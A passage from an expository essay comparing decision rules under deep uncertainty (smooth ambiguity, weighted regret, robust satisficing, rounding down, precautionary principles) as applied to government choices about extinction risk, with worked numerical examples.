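If the original models in the choice between Hold and Change all have weight 1 and the new model has weight *w*, the largest weighted regret is 16 for Hold and the greater of 10 and 30*w* for Change. The government keeps Change as long as *w* is below 0.53, so it switches to Hold only if it finds the new model more than about half as credible as the others.

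Halpern and Leung stress that their way of updating the weights is suitable only if the process behind the observations is stable, as with repeated tosses of one coin. There are no repeated trials of human survival, so a government would have to choose many of the weights by judgement.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) proposed the smooth ambiguity model, in which every member affects the score. The chooser gives the members weights that add up to 1, applies a function φ to the expected value on each member, and takes the weighted average of the results. Applying φ in reverse turns the average back into an ordinary value. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises less steeply at higher values, bad members count for more than their weights alone would imply, and the chooser is ambiguity averse.

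A common choice is φ(*x*) = −exp(−γ*x*), where a larger γ means more aversion to ambiguity. If member *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gives an option the expected value *x*ᵢ, the option's score is

−(1/γ) × ln[Σ *w*ᵢ exp(−γ*x*ᵢ)].

Suppose the government thinks that the chance of survival under Change could be 0.70, 0.83 or 0.96, and gives these values weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It then gives the new model a weight of 0.01 and reduces the other weights in proportion.

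| γ | Change's score at first | Score with the new model at 1% | Weight at which the new model makes Hold better |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (neutral) | 83.0 | 82.7 | 9.1% |
| 0.03 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 0.7% |

Hold always scores 80, so a government with γ at 0.03 keeps Change and one with γ at 0.05 gives it up. The new model can still settle a close decision, but its influence now depends on its credibility. The rule also handles hypotheses like doomsday sensibly, because a hypothesis under which two options have the same value adds the same amount to both sums and can't change which option ranks higher.

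The exponential function has a serious drawback: if γ stays fixed, large stakes push an option's score close to its worst value. Suppose survival is worth 10,000 instead of 100, perhaps because the government has started counting future people. Hold then scores 8,000. With γ still at 0.03, Change scores only 7,040 on the original set, barely above its worst value of 7,000. Adding the new model, with a weight of only 1%, lowers Change's score to 5,154, close to the new worst value of 5,000.

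A related rule helps to explain this. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) describes "variational" preferences, under which a person adds a penalty to the expected value on each probability function and then takes the lowest total. A larger penalty makes a function less likely to determine the result. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for functions inside the set and infinite for those outside it. For example, suppose the government puts no penalty on 0.83, a penalty of 11 on 0.70 and one of 35 on the new model. The totals for Change are then 83, 70 + 11 = 81 and 50 + 35 = 85, so Change scores 81 both before and after the new model is added.

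The exponential score similarly equals the result of letting an imaginary opponent shift weight towards the bad members, with a penalty for each shift. The penalty for moving all the weight to a member that started with weight *w* is ln(1/*w*)/γ, which is about 154 for the new model. This is large enough to prevent such a move when the expected values lie between 50 and 96, but trivial when they lie between 5,000 and 9,600.

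A government can avoid this dependence on scale by using φ(*x*) = log *x*. Change then scores 82.4 at first and 82.0 with the new model, or 100 times as much if the stakes are 100 times as great. But the logarithm falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, so if extinction is worth 0 and is certain on some member, the option scores zero however small that member's weight is. With the doomsday hypothesis in the set, even at a weight of one in a trillion, Hold and Change both score zero and the government chooses Feast. The exponential function, which limits the effect of such a member, may describe a person's everyday choices just as well as the logarithm does.

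### Sets ranked by confidence

The smooth model requires a numerical weight for every probability function in the set. A theory by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) requires less than this. A person judges how reliable the information behind each function is, discards the functions whose information is not reliable enough, and applies maxmin to the rest. Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have since developed theories that use several nested sets of probability functions. The person is more confident in the larger sets because they leave out fewer possibilities, and the stakes of a decision determine which set to use.

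In an invented version of the main example, the government might have these four sets.

| Confidence in the set | Survival chance under Change | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | exactly 0.83 | Change |
| Moderate | 0.81 to 0.86 | Change |
| High | 0.70 to 0.96 | Hold |
| Very high | 0.50 to 0.96 | Hold |

The new model appears only in the largest set, so it can't affect a decision that requires only moderate confidence. The government has to rank the models by credibility, but doesn't need to say how much more credible one is than another. These theories also separate belief from taste, so two officials can agree on all four sets but disagree about how much confidence a decision requires.

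Some scientific bodies already report confidence in a similar way. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", alongside a scale of likelihood. A government could use such reports to build its sets.

It is reasonable to want more confidence when more is at stake. A person might bet a small sum on a rough estimate of tomorrow's weather, but want a safety margin when designing a dam. No decision has higher stakes than one about extinction, so the government would use its largest set for these decisions. That set contains the model with the hidden flaw. It may also contain the doomsday hypothesis, and if it does, maxmin again selects Feast. The government could use the moderate set for extinction too, but it would then have to explain why it demands more confidence for building a dam than for a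 decision about extinction.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed using evidence to discard members. As Halpern and Leung describe it, a person drops every member whose likelihood, relative to that of the best-supported member, doesn't exceed some threshold. The rule doesn't depend on the stakes, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the rule needs observations that favour some members over others.

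### Degrees of justification

Another response is to make the verdict a matter of degree. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announce the winners of an essay competition on how altruists should act when they can't compare the long-term effects of their actions. One winner, Magnus Vinding, criticises the veto that maximality gives to a single member. He suggests that one option can be better justified than another to some degree, and illustrates this with the formula

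degree = (difference between the midpoints) / (sum of the half-widths).

In the earlier example of a pause in AI development, supporting the pause was worth between −10 and 30, and maximality permitted every option. Vinding's formula favours supporting the pause over doing nothing to a degree of 10/20, or 0.5. If the range ran from −98 to 98, the degree would be zero, but maximality would still permit both options.

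But it does little to limit the influence of extreme members. Before the new model joins the set, it favours Change over Hold to a degree of 3/13, or 0.23. Afterwards, it favours Hold over Change to a degree of 7/23, or 0.30. A slightly pessimistic model would have had less effect than a very pessimistic one, but the formula uses only the ends of each range, regardless of how credible they are.

Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, objects that adding the same background consequences to two options can change which one the formula ranks higher.

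| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A plus background | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B plus background | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The background is worth 6 on the first member and 0 on the others, whichever option the person chooses, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But the formula ranks A higher without the background and B higher with it.

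Clifton suggests a better version might take the midpoint of the *differences* between two options. The background then cancels out, and A minus B ranges from −2 to 4, with a midpoint of 1. But this version can rank options in a circle. Suppose that on three members X is worth (6, 6, 0), Y is worth (2, 8, 2) and Z is worth 4 throughout. The midpoint of X minus Y is 1, so X beats Y. Likewise, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Clifton isn't sure that a graded preference has to avoid such circles.

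The judges also had more general doubts. Mogensen points out that whether a person should prefer one option to another looks like a yes-or-no question, so it is unclear what an answer of 0.23 means. Clifton suspects that the edges of a real person's set are too blurred to determine even which option the formula favours. If nobody can say where between 0.50 and 0.70 the worst survival chance under Change lies, the degree might be anything from 0.30 in favour of Hold to 0.23 in favour of Change.

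### Counting the members on each side

Some policy analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well under a wide range of assumptions instead of one that is best under their favourite assumptions. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this approach, called "robust satisficing", in the work of Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. In one study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They ran a computer model on 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions and measured each policy's regret. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technology became more productive as its use spread or people learned about it by adopting it.

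Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of probabilities to an electorate. Under the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each probability function in the set in effect votes for the option it ranks best. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. An option gets a vote from every probability function that gives it a good enough expected value.

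Both rules need a way to measure how much of the set favours an option. Suppose the government counts every survival chance between 0.70 and 0.96 equally. Change is better than Hold on 16/26 of the range, about 62%, so the domain criterion selects Change. If the government then extends the range down to 0.50, still counting every chance equally, this share falls to 35% and the criterion selects Hold. But if it gives the new model a weight of 1% and leaves the rest of the measure alone, the share is still 61% and the criterion still selects Change. The verdict therefore depends on the measure, and the set does not determine which measure to use.

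The domain criterion also suffers from vote-splitting. Suppose the government can introduce Change in the north first or in the south first, and each version is slightly better than the other on half of the members that favour Change. Each then gets 31% of the vote, and Hold wins with 38%. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to prefer robust satisficing, since analysts could divide any policy into many versions. Robust satisficing avoids this problem only if "good enough" means a fixed level of value. RAND's analysts usually define it by regret, and adding an option can then change which others count as acceptable, as adding the bunkers did. Mogensen and Thorstad add that an outcome can be catastrophic without being much worse than the best one available. A runaway greenhouse effect that left the Earth uninhabitable would be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented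 it.

The choice between Hold and Change depends on the level the government sets. If 75 is good enough, Hold is acceptable on every member and Change on only 81% of the original range, so the government chooses Hold. If it wants at least 85, Hold is never acceptable and Change is acceptable on 42% of the range, so it chooses Change. The new model changes neither choice. Robust satisficing limits the influence of extreme members by ignoring how far an option falls short. This is a serious drawback in decisions about extinction, because a member with a survival chance of 0.74 counts against Change exactly as much as one on which extinction is certain.

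Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper problem about the measure itself, based on an old objection of Savage's. If the government treats its weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 as probabilities that the survival chance is 0.70, 0.83 or 0.96, the ordinary rules of probability give a single survival chance of 0.83. This removes the ambiguity and leaves the government with the precise probability it said the evidence couldn't justify. The objection also applies to the smooth model.

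One reply is that no member is the correct one, so a member's weight isn't the probability that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, and point out that RAND's analysts often write about "unknown" probabilities, as though one member were correct and we didn't know which. Experience can't yet show whether the approach works for very long-term decisions, because nobody has seen how policies chosen this way turn out.

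### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

A person can also treat the probability of very unlikely possibilities as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives two defences of this practice. The first applies to known chances, such as the chance that a fair coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, and is that people may reasonably care about what is likely to happen as well as about expected value. The second applies to small probabilities that reflect our uncertainty about how the world works. Just as we can't reliably tell 10.4 centimetres from 10.6 with a ruler marked only in centimetres, we can seldom tell a probability of one in a billion from one in two billion with the evidence we have, so perhaps we may treat both as zero.

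Suppose the government ignores every model it gives a weight below 2%. It then ignores the model with the hidden flaw and chooses Change. But this result depends on how it divides the possibilities into models. If engineers identify twenty flaws, each with a weight of 0.5% and reducing the survival chance to 0.50, the government ignores all of them. Together they have a weight of 10%, enough to make Hold better even for a government that simply maximises expected value.

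Rethink Priorities discusses a case from Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is on course to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice that reduces the risk by one in a billion. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts, although together they could save humanity. Rethink Priorities regards this as a problem mainly for people who ignore known chances, and thinks uncertain ones are easier to ignore.

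Even so, Rethink Priorities is troubled by a hypothetical case in which the evidence puts an anti-asteroid missile's chance of success anywhere between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding that chance down to zero seems reckless. It thinks the strongest response is that people may act on any probability in the range and should choose among them by comparing how bad the possible errors would be. Giving up a chance to save humanity is worse than wasting a missile, so they should use a higher figure.

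This advice is sensible, but it defeats much of the purpose of rounding down. If the choice of probability depends on how bad an error would be, a cautious government deciding about extinction will often choose the most alarming probability. Rethink Priorities considers rounding down more acceptable when there are small risks on both sides, for instance if a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

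In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) warns against dismissing high stakes because they are unlikely. Even if a model with 99% credibility implies that little is at stake, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Suppose survival is worth 100 on models with a combined weight of 99% and 100,000 on a model with a weight of 1%. Its expected value is 99 + 1,000 = 1,099, and about 91% of this comes from the unlikely model. Giving a model a small weight therefore limits its influence only if the values on that model aren't too large.

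Chappell allows two exceptions. High stakes on one side may cancel out equally high stakes on the other, and people may ignore a possibility they sincerely consider vanishingly unlikely. He puts a stranger's promise of an enormous reward for your wallet in this second category.

Toby Crisford, in a comment on Chappell's essay, at first objected that any hypothesis on which humanity has an enormous future must include implausibly tiny risks of extinction for each later century. He withdrew the objection after realising that the risk could fall quite slowly. If the risk in century *N* is 1/*N*, starting with the second century, the chance of surviving through century *N* is

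(1/2) × (2/3) × … × ((*N* − 1)/*N*) = 1/*N*.

The expected number of centuries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. So a person can give some credence to a future with enormous stakes without being unreasonably confident about any particular century.

Chappell also argues that the possibility that we are completely ignorant about the long-term future doesn't affect the decision. If we know nothing about that future according to some credible models, and good institutions are likely to help according to others, only the second group of models matters. DiGiovanni replies that this argument works against people who have precise probabilities and expect the predictable effects of their actions to fade over time, but not against people whose expected values are wide ranges, because a small advantage isn't enough to make one such range better than another.

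### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each rule recommends for the original set of models and after the government adds the model in which the chance of survival under Change is 0.50.

| Rule | What it needs besides the set | Original set | With the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | nothing | Hold | Hold |
| α-maxmin | an attitude to ambiguity, α | Change if α is above 0.385 | Change if α is above 0.652 |
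| Maximality | nothing | either | either |
| Ellsberg's rule | a best estimate and confidence in it, ρ | Change if ρ is above 0.77 | Change if ρ is above 0.91 |
| Minimax regret | a full list of options | Change | Hold |
| Weighted regret | a list of options and a credibility weight for each member | Change | Change if the new model's weight is below 0.53 |
| Smooth model, γ = 0.03 | weights that add up to 1, and a function φ | Change | Change |
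| Smooth model, γ = 0.05 | the same | Change | Hold |
| Variational preferences, penalties of 0, 11 and 35 | a penalty for each member | Change | Change |
| Ranked sets, moderate confidence | a ranking of members and a required level of confidence | Change | Change |
| Ranked sets, very high confidence | the same | Hold | Hold |
| Degrees of justification | nothing | Change, to degree 0.23 | Hold, to degree 0.30 |
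| Domain criterion, every chance counted equally | a measure of the set | Change | Hold |
| Robust satisficing, 75 is good enough | a measure and a level of value | Hold | Hold |
| Robust satisficing, 85 is good enough | the same | Change | Change |
| Rounding down below 2%, then comparing midpoints | a weight for each member and a cut-off | Change | Change |

Minimax regret and degrees of justification don't use weights, and the new model reverses the results of both rules, however far-fetched the model is. Weighted regret, the smooth ambiguity model, variational preferences, ranked sets and rounding down can all still select Change when the new model has little credibility, but someone has to judge how credible it is.

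That judgement may be as hard as the original one. Suppose the government can say only that the new model deserves a weight between 0.1% and 20%. With γ at 0.03, the smooth model gives Change a score of 81.4 at the bottom of that range and 72.4 at the top. Hold's score of 80 lies between them, so the government again has a range of values and no rule for choosing. Mogensen and Thorstad think it implausible to demand precise weights from people whose evidence is too poor for precise probabilities. A government can avoid the problem if it knows the weight is below 2.9%, the point above which Hold is better. This is much easier than knowing the exact weight, and a government might be able to do it for a model that hardly any expert believes.

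## Arguments for and against giving worst cases extra weight

Even a government that knows how credible each model is must decide how cautious to be, and other people will bear the consequences. Few philosophers think anyone should always choose by the worst case, because that would rule out even everyday activities like crossing a road. A more promising defence of worst-case reasoning limits it to particular circumstances.

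### When caution is reasonable

Stephen Gardiner gave such a defence in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using conditions he took mostly from John Rawls's theory of justice. He thinks it is reasonable to follow maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, when four conditions hold:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
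3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an experiment that would slightly improve the flu vaccine but might release a deadly virus. Nobody can estimate the chance of a release, but viruses have escaped from laboratories before. If the government refuses permission, people miss out on a small gain and stay about as well off as they are now. All four conditions hold, and it is hard to fault the government for refusing.

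Other decisions about extinction fit these conditions less well. The first condition holds for some threats but not for asteroids, whose past impacts astronomers can study. Even a wide range of probabilities contains some information. Maximin does not use it, while the maxmin rule uses at least the lower end of the range.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Hold, the policy of keeping present defences, gives a 0.80 chance of survival, so the worst outcome under Hold, as under Change, is extinction, and everyone cares about doing better than extinction. We could instead treat the 0.80 chance as the guaranteed minimum, but Change might raise that chance to 0.96. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, that gain is worth 1.28 billion lives in expectation, and counting future people makes it larger.

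A vast possible future makes caution harder to defend, even when the cautious option is perfectly safe. Suppose that rejecting a new technology guarantees a future worth 100, while adopting it leads either to extinction or to a future worth 10,000. A defender of caution could say that anything beyond a long and decent future matters little. That is a claim about value, and people who think every additional good life matters equally will reject it.

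Most people consider extinction unacceptable, but the third condition supports caution only if the cautious option rules extinction out. If every option carries some risk of it, they all have an unacceptable possible outcome.

The fourth condition would probably exclude the doomsday hypothesis, and with it the argument for spending the defence budget on celebrations. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about much else in this area accept a similar requirement. But if "realistic" means "above some minimum probability", we lack the information to apply the fourth condition whenever the first one holds. Scientists would have to judge whether a mechanism is plausible without saying how probable it is. They can sometimes do that, but probably not for the model in which Change has a hidden flaw.

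*There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution. It proposes that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), questions whether ambiguity is the right reason for caution. She argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when we know their probabilities. The difference matters when evidence improves. If scientists established that the laboratory's experiment had exactly a 1% chance of releasing the virus, a government that objected only to the ambiguity would no longer have a reason to object, but one that gave bad outcomes extra weight would still have one.

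### Changing plans and refusing free information

Ambiguity aversion looks less reasonable when people make several choices in a row. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show this in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* with a variant of Ellsberg's urn. With Ellsberg's original colours and prizes, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. You win $100 if the ball drawn is yellow, and you may choose either red or black as a second winning colour.

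| Second winning colour | Expected payoff at first | Expected payoff if you learn that the ball isn't yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 to $100 | $33.33 to $100 |
| Black | exactly $66.67 | $0 to $66.67 |

A maxmin chooser picks black. Suppose that before you choose, a friend who has seen the ball offers to tell you for free whether it is yellow. If it is, you win either way. If it isn't, the chance of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and a maxmin chooser switches to red.

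A maxmin chooser who foresees the switch will refuse to hear the news. Hearing it amounts to betting on red or yellow, which has a worst-case expected payoff of $33.33. Refusing it means betting on black or yellow, which has an expected payoff of $66.67, so this person would pay up to $33.33 to avoid the news.

A person who doesn't foresee the switch can do even worse. Suppose they can have the bet on red and yellow for free, or pay $1 to choose the second colour after hearing whether the ball is yellow. They pay, intending to choose black, but choose red if the ball isn't yellow. They end up $1 poorer with the bet they could have had for free.

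Sticking to the plan avoids both results but can lead to what economics teachers usually call the sunk-cost mistake. Suppose yellow wins only if you pay a fee in advance. At a fee of $30, betting on black and yellow is worth $36.67, more than the $33.33 from betting on red alone, so you pay and plan to choose black. At a fee of $40, you don't pay, and you choose red. Once you know the ball isn't yellow, the fee no longer affects which colour wins, but it still determines which one you choose.

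The same thing could happen with the threat of extinction. Suppose the three colours are diseases, the prize is survival, and the government has a vaccine against the third disease and can afford one more. A maxmin government would cancel a free test for the third disease, because the lowest chance of survival is 2/3 without the test and 1/3 with it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that people who thought through these consequences would be embarrassed by their ambiguity aversion and give it up. Their criticism covers the smooth ambiguity model as well as maxmin, but they leave aside minimax regret and theories on which people can't rank every pair of options.

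In reply, Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that a person who refuses the news is giving up information in order to commit to a choice. You can rely on yourself to choose black only if you don't hear the news. Similarly, a smoker flushes away his cigarettes because he expects to smoke them against his present wishes, not because he dislikes having options.

Siniscalchi tests this explanation by making the information useful. Suppose that without the news you can bet either on red and yellow together or on black alone, so the best lower expected payoff is $33.33. With the news, you can take the prize if the ball is yellow and otherwise choose between red and black. Committing to black in advance would raise the lower expected payoff to $66.67, so the news is worth having if you can commit. If you can't, you will choose red and stay at $33.33, and the lack of commitment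 exactly cancels the value of the information.

More generally, a theory can't allow every kind of ambiguity aversion while also having people judge each decision only by what may still happen and always carry out their original plan. Siniscalchi thinks a theorist may reasonably choose any two of these properties. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with smoking, because an addiction is a fact about the body, while people can revise how they think about uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that if someone still has these preferences after reflection, a critic who calls the preferences embarrassing is only expressing a personal taste.

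That is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it is less satisfying when a government decides for others, because citizens who might die of the disease could fairly ask why officials cancelled a free test. The government could avoid this problem by fixing its response by law in advance, but it would then have to defend following the law after the test showed that another vaccine had the better worst case.

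### Turning down a certain gain

Adam Elga raises a similar problem for people who don't rank every option. He describes two bets that together guarantee a gain of $5. Bet A is worth taking if the disputed claim has a probability below 0.6, and bet B if the probability is above 0.4. Anyone with a single probability will therefore want at least one of them, while maximality allows someone with a wide range of probabilities to refuse both. Elga concludes that rational people should have precise probabilities.

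One reply is that a person who knows both offers are coming should choose among plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets is worth $5 under every member of the set and taking neither is worth nothing, so maximality rules out the plan of refusing both. Elga objects that once the offer of A has passed, B is the same bet whether or not the person was ever offered A. It seems odd that refusing B should be acceptable for someone who was never offered A but wrong for someone who turned it down.

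The objection depends on the assumption that past choices can't matter. DiGiovanni denied this when defending incomplete preferences against a similar argument about trades. People who care about carrying out a sensible plan have a reason to take their past choices into account. But this reply works poorly for extinction if different governments make the two decisions. Suppose one programme raises the chance of survival by 1.5 percentage points if some claim is true and lowers it by 1 point if it is false, and another does the reverse. Together they are certain to add half a point. Two successive governments could each permissibly refuse the programme before them, and neither would have planned to refuse both, which is what maximality forbids.

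### Peterson's impossibility results

Gardiner applies the precautionary principle only under certain conditions. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that several precise versions of it contradict other plausible principles. Stewart strengthens two of Peterson's results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024).

Under the version in the first result, we should reject an option that is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, and if the two are equally likely to do so, both are acceptable. This conflicts with a condition called covariance, under which an option improves when a worse outcome becomes less likely and a better one more likely.

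| Policy | A billion people die | Everyone dies | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Canal | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Both policies have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under the precautionary principle. But Levee swaps the chances that Canal gives the two catastrophes, and covariance requires choosing Levee because it makes extinction, the worse of the two, less likely.

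Peterson's proof also assumed that people can rank all options and never choose one that is worse in every respect. Stewart shows that neither assumption is necessary. A defender of precaution can still avoid the proof's conclusion by dropping the clause about equally likely catastrophes. The defender loses little by doing so, since someone worried about catastrophes has every reason to care how bad they are.

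The principle in the second result is weaker. It forbids an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than its rival to lead to a catastrophe, the catastrophes are comparably bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. It conflicts with what Peterson calls an Archimedean condition, under which better ordinary outcomes can compensate for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of extinction, an 89% chance of a poor future and a 10% chance of a wonderful one. A rival has a 2%, 8% and 90% chance of the same outcomes. If an extra percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", the principle forbids the rival, though many people would find it acceptable.

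Critics replied that precaution is mainly for cases where Peterson's assumptions fail. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that people facing deep uncertainty may be unable to compare outcomes such as extinction and ordinary losses. Daniel Steel argued that any choice of a gain that would exactly offset a higher chance of catastrophe is arbitrary.

Stewart meets both objections by stating the conditions in terms of which options are acceptable in a choice, without assuming that anyone can rank them. The conditions therefore allow for events whose likelihoods cannot be compared and for acceptable options whose values are incommensurable. The compensation also does not have to be exact, because the new Archimedean condition requires only at least one pair of options like the two policies above in which the more dangerous one is acceptable.

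The contradiction follows almost immediately, because one condition forbids what the other permits. The theorem therefore clarifies the choice facing defenders of precaution more than it refutes them. If they drop the Archimedean condition, they must say that no improvement in humanity's other prospects, however great, could justify the extra percentage point, which is hard to accept for the same reason as Gardiner's second condition. If they weaken the precautionary principle instead, they must let the size of the benefits matter.

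When a government following maxmin knows the probabilities, it maximises expected value, so it accepts the more dangerous policy if the wonderful future is good enough. Peterson's results count against rules based only on the probability of catastrophe, but not against every rule that gives bad cases extra weight.

Stewart's alternative first discards every option that isn't best under at least one probability distribution in the set, as E-admissibility requires, and then applies maxmin to the rest. In Troffaes's coin example, maxmin alone selects the certain payment of 2.35, but Stewart's rule discards that option and selects the bet that pays 3 or 2.

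The rule does less to limit extreme assumptions about extinction. Hold and Change both pass the first step, and maxmin then selects Hold. If the set includes the doomsday hypothesis, celebrations also pass the first step and are selected at the second. The rule can also be less cautious than maxmin. In the choice between two vaccines and shelters, it rules out the shelters, which maxmin requires.

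Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected value. As Stewart notes, some people will object to any strict order, because a very large advantage in either safety or expected value seems worth some loss in the other.

### Caution on behalf of others

A person who turns down a bet on black out of caution bears the consequences alone, but a doctor or a government imposes its caution on others. Rowe and Voorhoeve regard ambiguity as a burden on the patient, and they distinguish ambiguity about each person's prospects from ambiguity about the total for the group. If a treatment will cure exactly one of two patients, but nobody knows each patient's chance of being cured, each patient's prospects are ambiguous but the number cured is not. If the treatment will cure both or neither, again with unknown chances, the number cured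 is ambiguous too. Extinction is like the second treatment, because everyone survives or nobody does. Their theory therefore gives a government two reasons to avoid ambiguity about extinction, since both each person's prospects and the number of survivors are ambiguous.

Jabarian argues that treating ambiguity as a moral cost can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose that their patient Ann needs two doses of medicine, and that her doctor can use an old medicine with known effects or a new one with unknown effects for each dose. Jabarian represents her treatment by two draws from an urn, with the ball put back in between, and she recovers if the colours match. The old medicine corresponds to an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, so using it twice cures her with probability 0.5. The new one corresponds to an urn in which the proportion of red balls, *p*, is unknown. Using it twice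 cures her with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is never less than 0.5. If *p* is 0.8, for example, her chance is 0.68. A doctor who avoids ambiguity at each step uses the old medicine twice, although using the new one twice is at least as good whatever *p* is.

This is a strong objection to treating every exposure to ambiguity as a drawback. It is weaker against a doctor who considers Ann's overall chance of recovery, which is exactly 0.5 with two old doses and between 0.5 and 1 with two new ones. α-maxmin therefore favours the new medicine whenever α is above zero, and maxmin permits it.

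Jabarian also questions the doctor's right to be cautious on Ann's behalf. If she would accept the more ambiguous treatment for the sake of a better life, the doctor has no good reason to overrule her. Likewise, planners should ordinarily use the citizens' attitude to ambiguity rather than their own, unless the planners have better information. Citizens may be averse to ambiguity in some policies and attracted to it in others.

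This raises the same difficulties as the earlier question of whose attitude to risk should count. Ann can choose her own treatment, but citizens who disagree about ambiguity must share one policy on extinction, and future people can't tell anyone what they think. Officials therefore can't easily follow everyone's wishes. But this doesn't justify treating their own caution as the safe default, since keeping present defences may also lead to deaths.

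### Precise but fragile probabilities

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis takes deep uncertainty seriously without using sets of probabilities. He thinks people should give a single best estimate and say how fragile it is, meaning how much they expect it would change if they investigated further. A person may give a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim about an obscure political question. More thought won't change the estimate for the coin, but an hour's reading might change the political estimate considerably.

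One of his objections to sets of probabilities is that people who use them can fail to learn from evidence. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and so includes every probability of heads between 0 and 1. After a hundred heads in a row, the range still runs from 0 to 1, because for any result the set contains a prior extreme enough to barely change. We expect far weaker evidence about extinction than a hundred coin tosses, so an extreme pessimistic prior might keep ruling out options indefinitely. A defender of sets could exclude such priors, but would need a reason other than inconvenience.

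Lewis also cites forecasters' track records. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro before 2019, and none did. Someone who gave a range of 5% to 60% could not have said that an even-money bet against a referendum was better than no bet. Lewis reports an average score of about 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. He knew little about many of the questions.

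Forecasters can check their answers, while no question about the very long-term future has yet resolved. Lewis replies that forecasters also have to go well beyond the available statistics, for instance when they judge an official's job security from a rumour. The comparison with forecasters gives some support to rough estimates, but less as the questions move further from anything forecasters have been tested on. Specialists and superforecasters gave very different probabilities of extinction, and nobody can yet say which group was more accurate.

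Lewis treats a fragile estimate as a reason to investigate rather than assume the worst. Suppose the government thinks the survival chance under Change is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.96. Its best estimate is 0.83, so it would adopt Change if it had to decide now. If a study could first reveal the true figure, the government would keep Hold if the figure were 0.70 and adopt Change if it were 0.96, for an expected value of (80 + 96)/2 = 88. This is 5 more than the expected value of adopting Change now, so the government should wait for the study unless waiting would lose more than 5. If no study could alter the estimate, it should adopt Change at once. A government can therefore justify some delay without giving bad cases extra weight, and unlike the person with the urn, it would give up some expected value to receive information.

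### How well people judge extinction risks

Many of these arguments rest on intuitions about what a sensible person would do. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested how well people make a simpler kind of decision about extinction, with known probabilities. In two experiments, they asked people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks so as to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. The final sample was the 2,072 participants who passed an attention check.

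For each risk, let *s* be the present chance of surviving it, *a* the increase in that chance if the whole budget went to it, and *v* the share of the budget it receives. The chance of surviving all three is

(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃).

Because the chances multiply, improving a poor chance of survival can be worth more than a much larger improvement in a good one. If the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. Elga and colleagues prove that the best division depends on the ratio *s*/*a* for each risk, with lower ratios deserving more money. If *k* risks are worth funding, each of them should get

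*v* = 1/*k* + (average ratio of the funded risks − its own ratio).

In an invented example with two risks, the chances of surviving them are now 0.5 and 0.7, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise its survival chance by 0.25. Dividing each current chance by that gain gives ratios of 2 and 2.8, so the more dangerous risk should get 90% of the money. The chance of surviving both risks is then about 52.6%, compared with 51.6% for an equal split.

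In the first experiment, 783 participants each solved six of 120 such problems. They spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread for which an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their answers averaged 1.03 and the best answers 0.83. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they gave far too little to those humanity was least likely to survive. A simple rule that treated danger and ease of reduction as separate considerations predicted their answers better than the correct formula.

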